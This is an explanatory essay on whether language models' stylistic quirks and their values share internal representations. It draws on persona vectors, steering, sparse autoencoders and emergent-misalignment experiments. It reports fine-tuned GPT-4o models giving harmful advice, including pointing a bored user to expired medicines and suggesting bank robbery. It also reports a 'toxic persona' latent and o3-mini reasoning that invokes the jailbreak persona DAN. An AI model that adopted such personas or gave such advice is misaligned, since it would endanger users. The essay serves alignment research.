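# Whether stylistic quirks and values share internal representations in language models

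## What is being compared and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to continue text from books and the web, then train it to answer as an assistant. The resulting assistant has a style, which includes its tone, phrases it often repeats, and perhaps frequent use of bullet points. It also has tendencies in what it recommends and how it treats the people it talks to. It is an open question whether the style and these tendencies depend on the same structure inside the model. The question matters in practice because users quickly notice a change in style but may not notice a change in these tendencies for a long time.

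OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1, the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on faulty computer code. When a user told the resulting model that they felt bored, it pointed them to the expired medicines in their cabinet. Only the advice is harmful. If a single model did both, would the two behaviors share a cause, so that a developer could have taken the goblins as a warning, or would they be unrelated?

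### Quirks, values and the cases in between

A stylistic quirk, or verbal tic, is a habit of wording or tone that a model shows far more often than the context calls for. For example, a model that keeps mentioning goblins in answers about database indexes, rather than folklore, has a quirk. A value disposition is a stable tendency to favour some ends or to treat people in some way, visible in choices and advice across many subjects. Unlike a single piece of bad advice, bad advice from the same model about money, medicine and marriage begins to establish a value disposition. A persona is the character a model is simulating, including its manner, opinions and values, so the term covers both quirks and value dispositions.

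Training can change how a model words its answer without changing whether it agrees to help. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* shows several versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each trained toward a different personality, responding to a question about where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring one suggests healthier approaches, and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone, but all of them refuse.

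Other cases are harder to sort. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers train assistants, illustrates style with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt reply tells the user to stop overthinking it, while the warm one suggests a single practice run and then some rest. The replies differ in style, but also in how they treat a frightened person, which is part of a value disposition. Sarcasm also involves both style and values, because it usually has a target. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) classifies sarcasm, impoliteness and hyperbole as "surface-stylistic" traits, but it includes sycophancy and hallucination in the same category, even though inventing facts is more than a stylistic flaw.

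Flattery is the borderline case between style and values that researchers have analysed most carefully. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which built a questionnaire for rating chatbots, found three separate factors in what people call sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Agreement concerns what the model endorses, while excitement is mostly tone, which raters rather liked. Praise also has some substance. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most of the excessive praise exaggerated the quality of the user's work, a false judgement that the user may act on.

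Aesthetic taste falls between stylistic quirks and values. A model that always picks the bleakest painting has a stable preference, which resembles a value, but the choice doesn't affect anyone's interests. People nonetheless see taste as a sign of character, and a model trained on human writing may have learned the same association.

The mixed cases matter because most of the available experiments use them. Few studies compare a purely verbal habit with a value, and we could infer little about a habit like mentioning goblins from a finding that sarcasm goes with cruelty.

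### Activations, directions and the persona-vector formula

The model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers. Each layer uses the current token and the ones before it to compute an adjustment, which it adds to the list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It contains information about the text so far and about what the model is likely to write next.

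A list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction is a vector in this activation space along which some property of the output varies. The idea that concepts correspond to directions predates today's assistants. Lambert traces it to Word2vec, an early system that turned words into vectors. In Word2vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

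Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a recipe for character traits in 2025 and called the result a persona vector. Later papers describe the steps in nearly the same way, and Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, give the quantities. A researcher writes a short description of the trait. A second language model turns the description into five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), one of each pair calling for the trait and the other suppressing it, along with forty questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and half of the questions stay in reserve for checking. The researcher averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in each group, and subtracts:

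$$v = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_j$$

Here $S^+$ is the set of answers that show the trait, $S^-$ is the set of answers that do not, and $a_i$ is the average activation for answer $i$ at one chosen layer. The vector $v$ is the mean activation for answers with the trait minus the mean activation for answers without it.

The same formula can produce a direction for a style or for a value, so researchers can compare the two directions. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used it to get a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, keeping only pairs of answers where another model, acting as judge, scored the altruistic answer at 50 or more out of 100 and its counterpart below 50. Zeng and colleagues applied it to 53 traits, including hyperbole and sarcasm as well as conscientiousness and evil.

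The subtraction, however, picks up everything that differs on average between the two groups of answers, including differences the researcher didn't intend. If the altruistic answers also happen to be warmer in tone, some warmth ends up in the altruism vector. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a direction built to capture sycophancy captured agreement in general, including agreement with users who were right. This kind of error is especially serious when comparing style with values, because careless example sets will produce an overlap between the two that exists only in the examples.

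### Steering, and what an overlap does

Researchers test whether a direction affects the output by adding a multiple of that direction to the model's activations while it generates text, which is called steering.

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait. When Feng and colleagues steered with their "outgoing" vector, the judge's score for outgoingness rose from 45.4 with no steering to 85.0 at $\alpha = 1$ and 97.7 at $\alpha = 2$, and it fell to 23.2 at $\alpha = -1$. Their "self-interested" vector had a much smaller effect, raising the score for self-interest only from 7.7 to 20.8 at $\alpha = 2$, which they attributed to the model's safety training. So if steering with a style doesn't change a model's selfishness, the two may be unconnected, or the selfishness may be hard to change by any method. Only steering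 with the selfishness vector itself can distinguish these explanations.

A direction may also detect a trait well without reliably producing it. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports this for the Big Five, the standard personality dimensions in psychology. Its vectors worked as probes, but how well they steered depended heavily on context, and an explicit personality cue in the prompt consistently overrode them. Zeng and colleagues also cite a proof that more than one vector can produce the same steering effects. "The sarcasm direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction that a particular method found.

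The usual measure of how nearly two directions coincide is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and -1 for opposite ones. Two coordinates are enough to see what it means for steering. Let a style have the direction $s = (3, 4)$ and a value the direction $v = (5, 0)$. Both have length 5, so

$$\cos(s, v) = \frac{s \cdot v}{|s|\,|v|} = \frac{3 \times 5 + 4 \times 0}{5 \times 5} = 0.6$$

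Suppose the current activation is $(2, 1)$. Adding $s$ once moves it to $(5, 5)$, so its position along $v$, which here is the first coordinate, goes from 2 to 5. The researcher meant to change only the style but has also moved the activation 3 units along the value direction. This shift is always the length of $s$ times the cosine between $s$ and $v$, here $5 \times 0.6$.

If the style direction is instead $s' = (0, 5)$, which has the same length but is perpendicular to $v$, the dot product and the cosine are both 0. Adding $s'$ moves the activation from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 6)$, so its position along $v$ stays at 2. At this layer, the style can therefore increase or decrease without moving the activation along the value direction.

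The last three words matter because later layers compute further on the activation and can turn a movement along $s'$ into one along a value direction. Conversely, a movement of 3 units along $v$ may not change the output if later layers don't use it. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) notes that its own finding of separate directions does not show that the model uses them independently, and that showing this requires steering.

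In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 is larger than chance would give. But real activations do not spread evenly through the space, so random directions are a poor baseline. A better baseline is the cosine between trait vectors from the same model that have no reason to be related.

A persona vector starts from a trait that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without one. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock:

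$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant and nearly all of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any given token. The directions $d_i$ are the SAE's latents. Researchers can interpret many of them by looking at the texts that activate them, though each label is still a person's guess. Lambert's lecture gives an example of what a single feature can do. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released for one day a version called Golden Gate Claude, in which it had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked for a love story, this Claude wrote about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge. This looks like a verbal tic, but Lambert describes a Claude that "couldn't stop being the bridge", which sounds more like a change of character. The output alone is not enough to tell which description is better.

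### Fine-tuning and the insecure-code experiment

Steering leaves the model unchanged, and its effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer computes its adjustment. Supervised fine-tuning makes a set of example answers more probable, token by token. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward score for each whole answer.

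LoRA is a cheap variant that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. For a $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can alter about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, the smallest possible setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, and LoRA learns 8,192. A change of that size can still have large effects. Betley and colleagues cite work in which one rank-1 LoRA was enough to reproduce the result of their own experiment.

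The medicine-cabinet advice comes from that experiment. Its result is called emergent misalignment, which means broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of data. The data were 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for something ordinary, such as a function that copies a file, and the answer is code with an undisclosed security hole. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as expected. Unexpectedly, it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight open questions unrelated to code, including what it would do as ruler of the world and whom it would invite to dinner. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. A copy of GPT-4o graded the answers for harm.

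*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues), the first report of the work, compared the model trained on insecure code with two controls. One was trained on the same requests with secure code as the answers, and it showed no misalignment. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. It showed no misalignment on the main questions. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the insecure model had ten training runs with different random seeds and each control had six. The assistant's text was identical in the two insecure data sets, but only one of them produced misalignment on the main questions, so the text of the training answers does not by itself determine how fine-tuning affects a model's values.

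It is unclear how far this result applies to goblins. Code with a hidden vulnerability harms the person who asked for it, so the training data was already closer to a value than to a quirk. The experiment shows that the effects of narrow training can spread widely, but it leaves open whether narrow training on a manner of speaking would do the same. The effect was also inconsistent. Four answers in five were fine, and the same training on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, produced bad answers only about 5% of the time.

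### Four senses of "share"

The claim that a quirk and a value share an internal representation can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

In the most literal sense, sharing a representation means having *the same direction*. A sarcasm vector and a contempt vector would then be one vector that researchers have found twice under two names. Vectors computed from separate sets of examples should have a cosine near 1. The examples need to include both sarcastic-but-kind and plain-but-contemptuous answers, so that the overlap cannot come from the examples themselves. Steering with either vector should also produce both traits in the same proportions. The answer can depend on the layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement, where the model goes along with a user's false claim, with genuine agreement, where the claim is true. In a Qwen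 model, the cosine between the two directions was about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. The early layers apparently represent only that the answer agrees with the user, so measuring at layer 5 alone would have suggested a single representation.

*Partly overlapping directions* have a cosine between 0 and 1, like the 0.6 in the worked example. Pushing the style also pushes the value, by a fraction that the geometry predicts. The cosine is the first piece of evidence, but researchers also need a steering experiment that measures both traits, and preferably a second one after removing the common component. If the value still moves once the style vector has no component along the value direction, the overlap was not the reason. The flattery results point toward separation, because the cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 at every layer, and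 steering one hardly moved the others, even after Vennemeyer and colleagues had projected the other directions out. Personality traits look more entangled. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found its trait directions "neither orthogonal nor independent", and forcing them to be perpendicular made the steering substantially weaker.

With *a common cause*, a representation of the persona drives both traits, so they can rise and fall together even if their directions are perpendicular. Similarly, low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, but moving the barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring rain. A researcher who steers a model to mention goblins more and sees no change in its advice therefore hasn't refuted a common cause. Testing for one requires a candidate for the persona representation (Betley and colleagues mention a "toxic persona" feature that other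 researchers found with an SAE), an intervention on it that shifts manner and values together, and a check that the correlation between manner and values disappears when the candidate is held constant. This sense is closest to what people mean when they ask whether a habit is a symptom.

Finally, manner and values may be connected through *shared weights*. The same matrices compute everything a model writes, so training that changes its manner may also change its values, even if no direction or persona representation connects the two while the model is running. Steering cannot test this, because it doesn't change the weights. Testing it requires fine-tuning a model on the manner and measuring its values, then comparing it with a control model that gets the same amount of training on the same subjects in a neutral manner. Without the control, a shift in values might be an effect of fine-tuning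 in general. The insecure-code experiment has this design and shows that the effects of training spread, but it does not show by itself whether they spread through a persona or only through the weights. A developer could treat the goblin habit as evidence about the model's current character if a persona drives both its manner and its values. If only the weights connect them, the habit is just evidence that some training had an effect, and the developer would have to test the values separately to find out whether they changed too.

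## The view that verbal habits are surface artifacts

The simplest position is that a verbal habit carries no information about a model's values. Developers reward whole answers, so when rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, training makes that word more common along with everything else in them, without changing the model's values. If ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors arose this way, it annoyed readers but gave OpenAI no reason to recheck the model's medical advice.

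### How a reward for an answer reaches a single word

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but often doesn't do what a user wants. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how people ranked model outputs and how those rankings guided the further training of GPT-3 that produced InstructGPT, an early assistant. Usually a second network, the reward model, learns from such rankings and scores new answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, also explains direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

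Under both methods the judgement covers the whole answer. A score of 0.8 contains no information about which sentence earned it, so the update spreads the credit over all the tokens. Suppose a model is answering a question about database indexes, and at one point it can write either "delve into" or "look at". It picks "delve" with probability $p = 0.2$. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of that choice, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The simplest form of reinforcement learning changes $\theta$ by

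$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(w_i - p)$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar R$ is the average reward, $w_i$ is 1 if the answer contains "delve" and 0 if it doesn't, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The model writes ten answers. Five are correct and earn a reward of 1, the other five earn 0, and $\bar R$ is therefore 0.5. "Delve" occurs in two answers, and both happen to be correct.

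| Answers | Number | $R - \bar R$ | $w - p$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with "delve" | 2 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Correct, without it | 3 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Wrong, without it | 5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The contributions add up to 1.0. With $\eta = 0.5$, $\theta$ rises from −1.39 to −0.89, and the probability of "delve" rises from 20% to 29%. If correctness has its own log-odds, the same rule raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 78%, which was the purpose of the reward. The word did not help make the answers correct, and the calculation has no term for honesty, the user's interests or any other value.

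The example depends on luck, though. If one of the two "delve" answers had been wrong and the total of correct answers had stayed at five, the contributions would have summed to zero. Over thousands of batches, lucky and unlucky coincidences mostly cancel, so a word becomes a lasting habit only if it appears with high reward more often than it would by chance. That could happen without any change in the model's values, either because the model already uses the word in its more careful answers or because raters slightly prefer text that contains it.

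### Do raters prefer the overused words?

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words whose rise in scientific abstracts probably came from language models. They found no evidence that model architecture, algorithm choice or training data caused the overuse. Their comparison of models was consistent with RLHF playing a role, but participants in an exploratory online study seemed to react to "delve" differently from the other words.

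*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for the reward account. Juzek and Ward took 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before language models were in wide use, and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B continue each one from its midpoint. The base model had only pretraining, while the Instruct model had also been trained on human preferences. The base model used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the Instruct model used it 51.4 times. For "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model did, 813 were also more frequent in its continuations than in the human-written second halves.

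Instruct also went through instruction tuning and safety training, so the word counts can't show that human preferences are the cause. Juzek and Ward therefore imitated the rating process. They generated 25,000 short abstracts from keywords and discarded those that were too short or too long or that contained a notorious word such as "delve", which left 8,710. From these they built 30 pairs with similar content and length but very different numbers of suspect words. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and asked them which abstract in each pair they preferred. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, and 52.4% of these favored the abstract with more suspect words.

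A preference that small could still have a large effect. If a reward model learned exactly this preference, its scores for the two versions would differ by $\ln(0.524/0.476) \approx 0.096$. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, training that fully optimised this objective would give

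$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\, e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the likelihood of the version with more of the words, relative to the plainer one, by 2.6 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by 6.8 at $\beta = 0.05$. Raters who can barely tell the versions apart could therefore produce a habit that users easily notice.

But the 52.4% figure is shaky. Juzek and Ward's significance test treats the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20 of them. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between raters and between pairs, and it gave 0.524 with a z-value of 33.2. That z-value measures the distance from zero, whereas an indifferent rater would score 0.5. With the implied standard error of about 0.016, the result is only about 1.5 standard errors from indifference, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in eight. Raters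 also chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word that rose most in the Instruct model, against 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants. They didn't train a model on the ratings, so the step from preference to habit remains an inference.

A preference for certain words may also reflect values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) ranks single tokens by the reward they receive. "Wonder" and "sonder" ranked highest in a reward model built on Google's Gemma, while "LOVE" and "LIFE" were near the top in one built on Llama, and "Create" and "Learning" in one built on Qwen. These words look more like ideals than neutral vocabulary. An assistant could still learn to write "wonder" more often without coming to value wonder, even though the reward used to train it reflected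 values.

The same verbal habit can appear across languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) summarises a follow-up by Juzek in which a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" was among the words GPT-4.1 overused in 24 of 34 languages. Training that reinforced only the English token would not obviously produce this. The model seems to have learned something closer to a register, a way of writing that suits an occasion, which is still very different from a value.

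### The survey of frontier models

Llama 3.2-3B is a small model. The largest survey of the leading commercial models is *The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, April 2026). Wu, Li and colleagues collected 160,000 responses in English and Chinese from eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and searched them for phrases from a dictionary. The dictionary's categories include flattering openers ("That's a great question!"), hedges, filler transitions such as "Furthermore", stock expressions of empathy, and overused words such as "delve" and "tapestry". They combined the results into a weighted index.

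Every model had tics, with the index ranging from 0.295 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.590 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where tics made up 12.3% of all tokens. Models produced four to six times as many tics on subjective tasks as on objective ones, and the rate roughly doubled between the first and twentieth turns of a conversation. When 120 people rated the models, average annoyance ranged from 1.78 to 3.67 out of 5, while average helpfulness ranged only from 3.98 to 4.45. Evidently, people can find a model annoying and still rate it nearly as helpful as the others. This fits the surface view, though helpfulness is only a rough proxy for values.

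Wu and colleagues attribute the tics to RLHF, arguing that raters mistake agreeableness for quality. Their evidence for this is correlational at best. All eight models are finished products, and the survey doesn't compare any of them with its base model or with a version that had less preference training. It reports correlations between features of the output and people's impressions, such as −0.87 between sycophancy and perceived naturalness, but none that involve training. Because the index counts flattering openers, any relation between tics and sycophancy also partly reflects how the index is defined.

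The study's dates are also a problem. It reports collecting data between 1 and 15 March 2026, but *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page in the model database of the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the model's release date as 16 April. Unless the researchers had early access, either the dates or the model's name must be wrong. They haven't released the raw responses, and the numbers need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

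In October 2026 the group published *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a critical review for which they collected no model responses. It separates verbal repetition and sycophancy, which the index had combined. Counting phrases measures language, while a test for sycophancy has to examine what the model endorsed. An assistant can repeat itself while rejecting a false claim, or flatter a user in one unremarkable sentence. Researchers can therefore test the surface view by recording the habit and the value separately.

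### The finding that tuning changes stylistic tokens

An older result seems to extend the view from single words to all of alignment tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model answer 1,000 questions. At each token, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how it ranked the tuned model's token. The Llama 2 base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three, and many of those were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here". Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a model to adopt an assistant's language style.

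Later work has weakened the inference that alignment is shallow. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned models on growing numbers of examples. About 100 were enough to improve style and formatting, but answers to mathematical and multi-step questions were still wrong, and reasoning kept improving with more data. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), the change of style helped the model reach correct answers more consistently, because an opening such as "To find" led it to restate the goal and work through the steps. These results concern reasoning rather than values. The first suggests that style and reasoning are partly separable, while the second shows that a change in style can also change the substance of an answer.

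Lin and colleagues' own list of shifted tokens poses a more serious difficulty for the surface view. It includes "sorry", "cannot" and the start of "apologize", and they count safety disclaimers as stylistic. If a user asks for something dangerous, the base model might begin with "Sure", while the tuned model begins with "I'm sorry, but I cannot". Given the tuned model's opening words, the base model will probably continue the refusal much as the tuned model does, so nearly every later token counts as unchanged. By this measure tuning has altered only a handful of tokens, but the user gets a refusal instead of instructions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) also finds that a few stylistic tokens are enough to steer a base model into the narrow range of continuations typical of tuned models.

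Someone who thinks manner and values are linked can therefore cite the finding as evidence. Tuning taught Llama 2 to thank the user, hedge and refuse, and these habits may all belong to one character, a polite and careful assistant. Lin and colleagues brought out this behaviour without tuning by giving base models a system prompt and three example answers in an assistant's style, some with safety disclaimers. The results matched or surpassed those of some tuned models, so the base models could apparently already simulate such an assistant.

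The association between politeness and refusals does not show that they share a representation. Developers wanted both, so training would have increased both even if the two had nothing in common inside the model. The example answers also combined a polite manner with caution. In Lambert's steroid example, training changed the tone but not the refusal.

### What the view predicts

If habits are surface artifacts, a developer can remove one without changing the model's values. There is some evidence that habits are easy to suppress. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human texts to continue. Most drifted toward dense, informational prose, but some stayed very close to the original style. To test the prediction, researchers have to change the model itself, because a filter that blocks "delve"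 during writing leaves the model unchanged. *Antislop* (2025) offers a starting point. Its software finds phrases that a model uses far more than human writers do, bans hundreds of them in a first round, and has settings for a DPO fine-tune. A researcher could compare the model's advice on money, medicine and marriage before and after such training, and check any change against a control model trained to avoid the same number of ordinary phrases.

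The view also predicts that values can change without the habit changing. The version of GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code, which recommended expired medicines, should use "delve" about as often as the original. Counting the word in both models' answers to the same questions would be an easy way to check.

The prediction about changing values is a better test than the others. Weak correlations between internal directions for manner and values would fit the surface view, as would removing a habit without affecting the model's advice, but both results are also compatible with a persona that drives manner and values separately. If changing that persona changes the model's values, its verbal habits should change too, whereas the surface view predicts that they won't.

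## The view that style and values belong to one persona

Language models are pretrained on text that people wrote and that often features characters. In this text, a speaker's manner usually comes with opinions and habits of conduct. For example, a film villain makes speeches about his own greatness and also hurts people, while a nurse on a health forum hedges her claims and doesn't want anyone to take the wrong dose. If a model learns each character as a unit, whatever inside the model produces the character's way of talking also produces the character's values, and changing either should change the other.

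If style and values belong to one persona, a model trained on harmful answers written in an ordinary tone should also begin to sound different. The surface view predicts that the model can become harmful and keep its verbal habits. The most detailed evidence for the persona view comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They searched GPT-4o for internal features that changed when narrow training made it broadly harmful, and several of the features they found concern tone.

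### How bad advice could bring in a whole character

Suppose a model has learned only two characters, an assistant and a cynic, and treats every answer as the work of one of them. After seeing an answer $x$, the probability of character $c$ is

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,P(x \mid c')}$$

The cynic starts with a probability of 1%. The assistant gives harmful answers to 1% of questions about cars, and the cynic to 50%. The assistant is sarcastic in 1% of its answers, and the cynic in 80%. If the training data contains harmful answers about cars, the cynic's probability rises to 34% after one answer and 96% after two. By then, the expected share of sarcastic answers to new questions has risen from 1.8% to 77%, even though both training answers had a neutral tone.

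Fine-tuning changes weights in small steps and doesn't apply Bayes' rule, but it creates a similar incentive to strengthen characters that would give the training answers, because this makes those answers more probable. Wang and colleagues propose this explanation for emergent misalignment. The model learns many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on narrow bad data strengthens the ones that fit the data, which makes their other behaviour more likely too.

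Their experiments with reinforcement fine-tuning also suggest that these characters already exist in the model. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written example, yet the trained models still became broadly misaligned. In its reasoning, the original o3-mini often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or DAN, a character that users invented to get around safety rules.

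### How the study found its latents

Wang and colleagues first extended the insecure-code experiment to other subjects. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers. Whatever the field, the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and those trained on correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

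To see what had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer. They used the base model and pretraining text for this, so the SAE's 2.1 million latents describe structure that was present before GPT-4o became an assistant. Then they ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment and computed, for each latent $j$,

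$$\Delta_j = \bar f_j^{\text{ after}} - \bar f_j^{\text{ before}}$$

where $\bar f_j$ is the latent's average activation. They averaged this difference over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most.

Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents to find out which ones affect its answers. They then tested the 40 that caused the most misalignment at a range of strengths, and used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Without this limit, a latent could score well just by damaging the model until it produced strange text. They kept the ten strongest latents, and subtracting these made the misaligned models less misaligned.

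### Six of the ten latents concern sarcasm or something close to it

The numbers in this table are the latents' ranks by how much the fine-tuning raised them.

| Latent | Label | Texts that activate it most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Quotations from morally dubious characters |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic remarks in reported speech |
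| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic lines from fictional characters |
| 340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense |
| 274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | Mixed genres |
| 249 | Understatement | Stories that play down something significant |
| 269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and experiences |
| 573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

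The latents that control the broad misbehaviour are about who is speaking and how. None of their labels mentions software security, medicine or cars, the subjects of the training data.

The toxic persona latent has the largest effect. GPT-4o steered with it answers like a comically evil character, and when a user offers it one wish, it asks for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Among jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety training), the latent is more active on those that give the assistant a new personality. This is part of why Wang and colleagues interpret it as a character rather than a single trait. Steering the original GPT-4o with this latent made the wrong answers more probable in every bad-advice data set and the correct answers less probable in almost every good-advice data set, so the incentive in the two-character example exists in a real model.

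The sarcasm latents do not simply duplicate the toxic persona latent. Wang and colleagues compared the directions of the ten latents by cosine similarity and found that they are more similar to each other than random latents are, but not equivalent. Four sarcasm latents (89, 31, 55 and 340) form the most similar group. Random latents are a lenient baseline, because all ten latents passed the same test for causing misalignment, and directions with similar effects are likely to have something in common.

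The latents also cause different kinds of harm. On a broader set of 179 prompts, steering with the toxic persona produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, while the general sarcasm latent, 31, did produce factual errors. Latent 55, sarcasm in fiction, had the strongest effect on how often GPT-4o gave satirical or absurd answers. The fine-tuned models showed different mixtures of these behaviours, and no mixture matched that of a single latent. "One persona" is therefore too simple a description of GPT-4o, which seems to have several related characters and tones that training can strengthen in different combinations.

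There is some evidence that a change in values brings a change in manner. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and latent 55 was more active in them. The obviously wrong advice isn't sarcastic in tone, and one example calmly tells a user who gets nosebleeds in the sauna to spend more time there. But some of the advice is so wrong that it could pass for deadpan satire, so its content may have suggested the tone. Absurd answers are also different from verbal tics, and this comparison used only one training run per data set.

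### Is a sarcasm latent about style?

One of the passages that most activate latent 89 is a parody of a yoga class that tells the reader to crash to the mat and land on their neck. This advice is harmful as well as sarcastic, so the latent may represent harmful instructions rather than their sarcastic tone. If so, it's no surprise that strengthening it makes a model harmful, and the result provides little evidence about style.

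This objection works well against latents 89 and 340, but less well against 31. The chats that activate 31 most include a harmless request for a sarcastic article about SWOT analysis, a business planning method, yet steering with 31 made GPT-4o's answers less accurate. But a grader may mistake sarcasm for factual error, since sarcastic people often say the opposite of what they mean. For example, the model might answer "Oh, obviously" when a user asks whether the moon is made of cheese.

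The scoring excludes some of these cases, because Wang and colleagues discarded answers that the grader marked as obviously sarcastic or absurd and sampled new ones. However, they told the grader not to mark harmful answers this way, even if the model seemed to be joking. Some of the misalignment that the sarcasm latents cause may therefore be harmful advice that a user wouldn't take seriously. To remove tone from the test, a researcher could steer with latent 31 and have the model choose between two treatments for a nosebleed by answering only A or B. If it chose the harmful one more often, and the control questions showed that it wasn't just answering in reverse, the latent would have changed more than the style.

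The study selected these ten latents because they cause misalignment, so it could have included a latent for goblins only if that latent made GPT-4o harmful. The study therefore shows that some ways of speaking are connected with harmful behavior in GPT-4o, but it can't show how common such connections are.

### The toxic persona rises before harmful answers appear

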